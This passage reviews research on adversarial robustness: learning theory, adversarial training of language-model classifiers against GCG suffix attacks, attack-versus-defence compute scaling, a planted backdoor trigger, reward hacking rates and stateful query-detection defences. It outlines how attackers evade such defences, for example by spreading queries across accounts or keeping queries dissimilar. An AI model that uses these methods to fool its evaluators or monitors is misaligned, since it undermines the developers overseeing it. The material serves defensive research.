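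People seem to classify images robustly and with few errors, which is evidence that a robust image classifier is possible. In Go, a perfectly robust evaluator exists as a mathematical function, but a network of practical size may be unable to represent it.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the second reason holds in a simple model. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input is $y\theta$ plus random noise, where $\theta$ is a fixed list of numbers, typically around 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate is much larger, with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. Still, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier's weights are the example multiplied by its label, $w=yx$, and it labels a new input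 by the sign of $w\cdot x$. This works because the classifier combines weak evidence from all $d$ coordinates.

Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction. The small effects add up, as in Song and colleagues' latent search. After training on a single example, the weights are mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, so the attack changes the score by roughly $\epsilon\, d\cdot d^{1/4}$, while an unmodified input scores only about $d$. A tiny $\epsilon$ is therefore enough when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, and the attack stops working once $n$ is of the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the error under attack stays near 50%, which a classifier could match by giving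 every input the same label. A hundred times as many coordinates therefore require roughly ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Classifiers that only add up weighted coordinates again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ doesn't, because rounding erases small changes.

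Images of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, resemble this second model, and the best networks of the time classified about 90% of them correctly under attack. Results were much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An adversarially trained network correctly classified all its training images even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. We would expect a gap that large between training and test results if there were too few training images.

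The extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and how often a small change alters the classifier's answer, which can be measured without labels. In theory and in experiments on images, they found that unlabelled data can supply much of what robust learning needs. However, more data doesn't always bring a robust model's accuracy closer to an ordinary model's. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in simple models like those of Schmidt and colleagues, the gap between the two models' error on unattacked inputs can grow at first as data are added.

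Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data are the main obstacle. Suppose a list of $M$ candidate classifiers contains a robust one. A learner can measure each candidate's worst-case error on the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples it needs grows only with $\log M$, so a list of $2^d$ candidates requires about $d$ examples. But the learner has to test all $2^d$ candidates, which is infeasible when $d$ is even a few hundred.

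Their main theorem shows that for some tasks, no algorithm in a large class can learn a robust classifier efficiently. They constructed a task in which the two classes are far apart along a few random directions, hidden among many others. Along those directions, many statistical averages match those of plain noise. A simple linear rule also separates the classes, but small changes to the input defeat it. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, yet an algorithm that learns through "statistical queries" needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with $d$. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, up to a small error. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, can work this way. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a similar task that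 is hard for every efficient algorithm, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

Neither result proves that attackers always win. The data requirement of Schmidt and colleagues is large but finite, and it doesn't concern a race in computing power, because the attack in their proof uses one fixed change per class and needs no search. Bubeck and colleagues designed their task to be hard, and their theorem doesn't show that judging Go positions or chatbot answers resembles it. Computational hardness can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs problems in which a classifier has many errors near ordinary inputs, but an attacker with limited computation rarely finds one. An attacker with unlimited computation would find them easily. So even if every practical evaluator has errors, an attacker may not have enough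 computing power to find them.

### How far retraining carries over

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the largest set of experiments outside Go on whether retraining protects a model against attacks that weren't used in the retraining. They turned language models into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. Two of the tasks, picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, are close to what a reward model does. The classifiers were built from Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion).

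The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. At each iteration, it uses the classifier's gradient to pick candidate replacements for single tokens, then keeps the one that most increases the probability of the wrong label. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels a text it had labelled correctly before.

Each round of adversarial training attacked 200 texts, added the results to a store, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts from the store and the original data. Later rounds used more attack iterations because weak attacks had stopped working. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary texts stayed the same or improved.

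The protection also held against GCG with twice as many iterations and against a weaker attack that doesn't use the gradient. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens shortly before the end of the text, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start of the text, no model was reliably protected. Only the position of the tokens had changed, so the classifiers had apparently become more robust to odd endings than to odd text in general.

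A weak attack that tries random tokens takes far less compute than GCG, but training against it helped less. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data of Howe and colleagues and found that none of the classifiers trained this way brought GCG's success rate below 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

Retraining an evaluator against one attack can make it slightly weaker against another. Tamber and colleagues trained a search engine's reranker not to raise a passage's score when someone inserts an unrelated sentence. Training cut the share of insertions that raised the score from 21% to 0.2%. But before training, gradient-guided token swaps had pushed an irrelevant passage to first place in 97.9% of cases, after an average of 62 steps. After training, the swaps worked every time and took an average of 52 steps.

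These experiments can't show how many flaws the retraining left untouched, because nobody has a full list. Canale avoided that problem by planting a known flaw. A small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a language model, made the model answer with a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a trigger. A second adapter then learned normal behaviour from harmless prompts. When half of those prompts contained the trigger, at most 256 examples removed the flaw at all five model sizes. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size. The second adapter could counteract the first but not edit it, so the planted flaw may have been unusually persistent. Even so, the same training method worked quickly if the defender knew to include the trigger in the examples, and mostly failed otherwise.

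### Attack and defence at equal spending

Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, Howe and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

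More attack compute helped smoothly. If $\rho$ is the share of attacks that succeed and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on each text, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=c\,\kappa^{a}$$

with constants $c$ and $a$ that depend on the model and the task. Taking $a=0.5$ as an illustration, a hundred times more compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 2% success rate to 17%. Such a curve has no point at which the attack abruptly stops improving.

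To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the success rate at 2%. They plotted the compute $A$ that the attacker needs per text against the compute $D$ that the defender has spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. At every model size studied, the slope $s$ was below 1, which means that

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ is 0.7, for instance, doubling $D$ raises $A$ by only 62%, so an attacker who also doubles its compute will succeed more than 2% of the time. The attacker therefore gains when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or a token position that the training had not covered.

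The slope compares growth rates, not total compute. $A$ is the compute used to attack one text, while $D$ is spent once and protects every text. On spam, a Pythia model needed adversarial training using only 0.001% of its pretraining compute to cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%, which was ten times the compute the attacker had spent on a single text. An attacker who has to fool the classifier on thousands of particular texts could easily use more compute than the defender. An attacker who needs only one success, on any text, can keep trying texts until one works, which takes about 50 attempts at a 2% success rate.

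Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more compute. As the models grew, the attacker also needed more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues project that, if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They found no model for which this was already true.

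Canale's reanalysis supports part of this projection. Its plan was public before the analysis began, which rules out choosing a method to suit the result. For Pythia spam classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute $B$ needed to bring GCG's success below 10% grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$B\propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much defence compute. GCG with a fixed number of iterations takes about ten times as much compute on that model, because every iteration runs the whole network. Relative to pretraining, the defence became cheaper, falling from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, with the last of these too uncertain to classify.

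The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which may have made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do. Canale also held the attack at 128 iterations, so the result doesn't show what happens if attackers increase their effort as models grow.

Attackers may not need to run the large model at every step, as Howe and colleagues' projection assumes they do. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the total computation it takes to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Gradient-based attacks took much more computation on larger models, but model size gave little protection against prompt templates, which take little computation. Attackers could also save computation by developing an attack on a smaller model and transferring it to a larger one.

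Image classifiers show a steadier benefit from size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average rate of successful attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted formula gives a success rate of zero at around 35 billion parameters, so it can't hold indefinitely. The tests used random changes, masks, corrupted images and similar attacks, but none that search for a particular model's weaknesses, so they are weak evidence about a determined attacker.

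The evidence that larger reward models are harder to exploit is mixed. They withstood more optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they weren't reliably better at ranking the flawed answers that Liu and colleagues collected. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead examines the models trained on the reward. Reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, became rarer as these models grew, but the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters, with clean data and the better of two reward designs. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute a defender needs to keep up with an attacker for classifiers, but none of these studies does so for reward models.

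### Making the attacker pay more

A defence can be worthwhile even if it can be broken. If an attack takes more compute than its gains justify, or more time than the evaluator stays in use, the evaluator's remaining errors do little harm. Besides retraining, a defender can use more compute for each evaluation, update the evaluator during the attack, or limit the attacker's queries.

Using more computation for each evaluation works best against shallow errors. In Go, deeper search largely stopped the gift attack but not the ring attacks, whose traps lay further ahead. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports a similar limit for language models that read images. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels, extra computation gave little benefit to a model with only light adversarial training. With a limit of 16 levels, it helped notably, even for models without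 any adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that extra computation helps when the attacked image still resembles the training data. Extra computation per evaluation also means the attacker needs more compute, because an attack that learns from the evaluator's scores has to run the evaluator for each score. But the defender has to use the extra computation on every ordinary input too.

Updating the evaluator during the attack removes the attacker's advantage of moving last if the update makes the attacker's earlier work useless. KataGo's updates made that work only partly useless, because attackers could retrain an earlier adversary instead of starting from scratch. Updating every few days might keep such an attacker permanently behind, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this. A developer who trains a language model against a reward model has an easier task, because they control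 both models and can pause the language model's training while people label its latest answers.

When the attacker can't see the evaluator's weights, the defender can limit queries, most simply with a cap. In the toy model with 1,000 flaws, after the defender has run 100,000 trials, an attacker capped at 100 queries has about a 20% chance of success. If the attacker opens ten accounts with 100 queries each, the chance rises to 89%.

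A more selective approach is to look for signs of an attack in the queries. Many black-box attacks on images start from one picture and submit hundreds of slightly altered copies to find which changes affect the score. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a "stateful" defence, which stores past queries and flags runs of them whose similarity passes a set threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for harmless reasons.

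The first version compared queries only within one account, so an attacker could spread an attack over several. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a faster method that reduces each query to a set of short codes called hashes. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Blacklight keeps the hashes from all accounts in one store and empties it about once a day. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) credits Blacklight with cutting the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

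Attackers adapted to this defence too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that newer attacks adjust the direction and size of their changes so that no two queries are similar enough to cross the threshold. Some of these attacks have got past Blacklight. A defender could also flag accounts that submit many images on which the classifier is almost undecided between two labels, since an attack has to submit such images. But an attack that has already submitted several is probably close to success.

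Similarity checks also work better against some attackers than others. They detect small variations on one input, but a generator that learns from scores can submit a different answer to a different prompt every time. An attacker who has downloaded the weights, as anyone can with KataGo and many reward models, can prepare the attack without querying the defender's copy. A language model in training has to query its reward model constantly to learn, so the only way to limit its queries is to train for fewer steps or score fewer answers, which also limits how much the model can improve.
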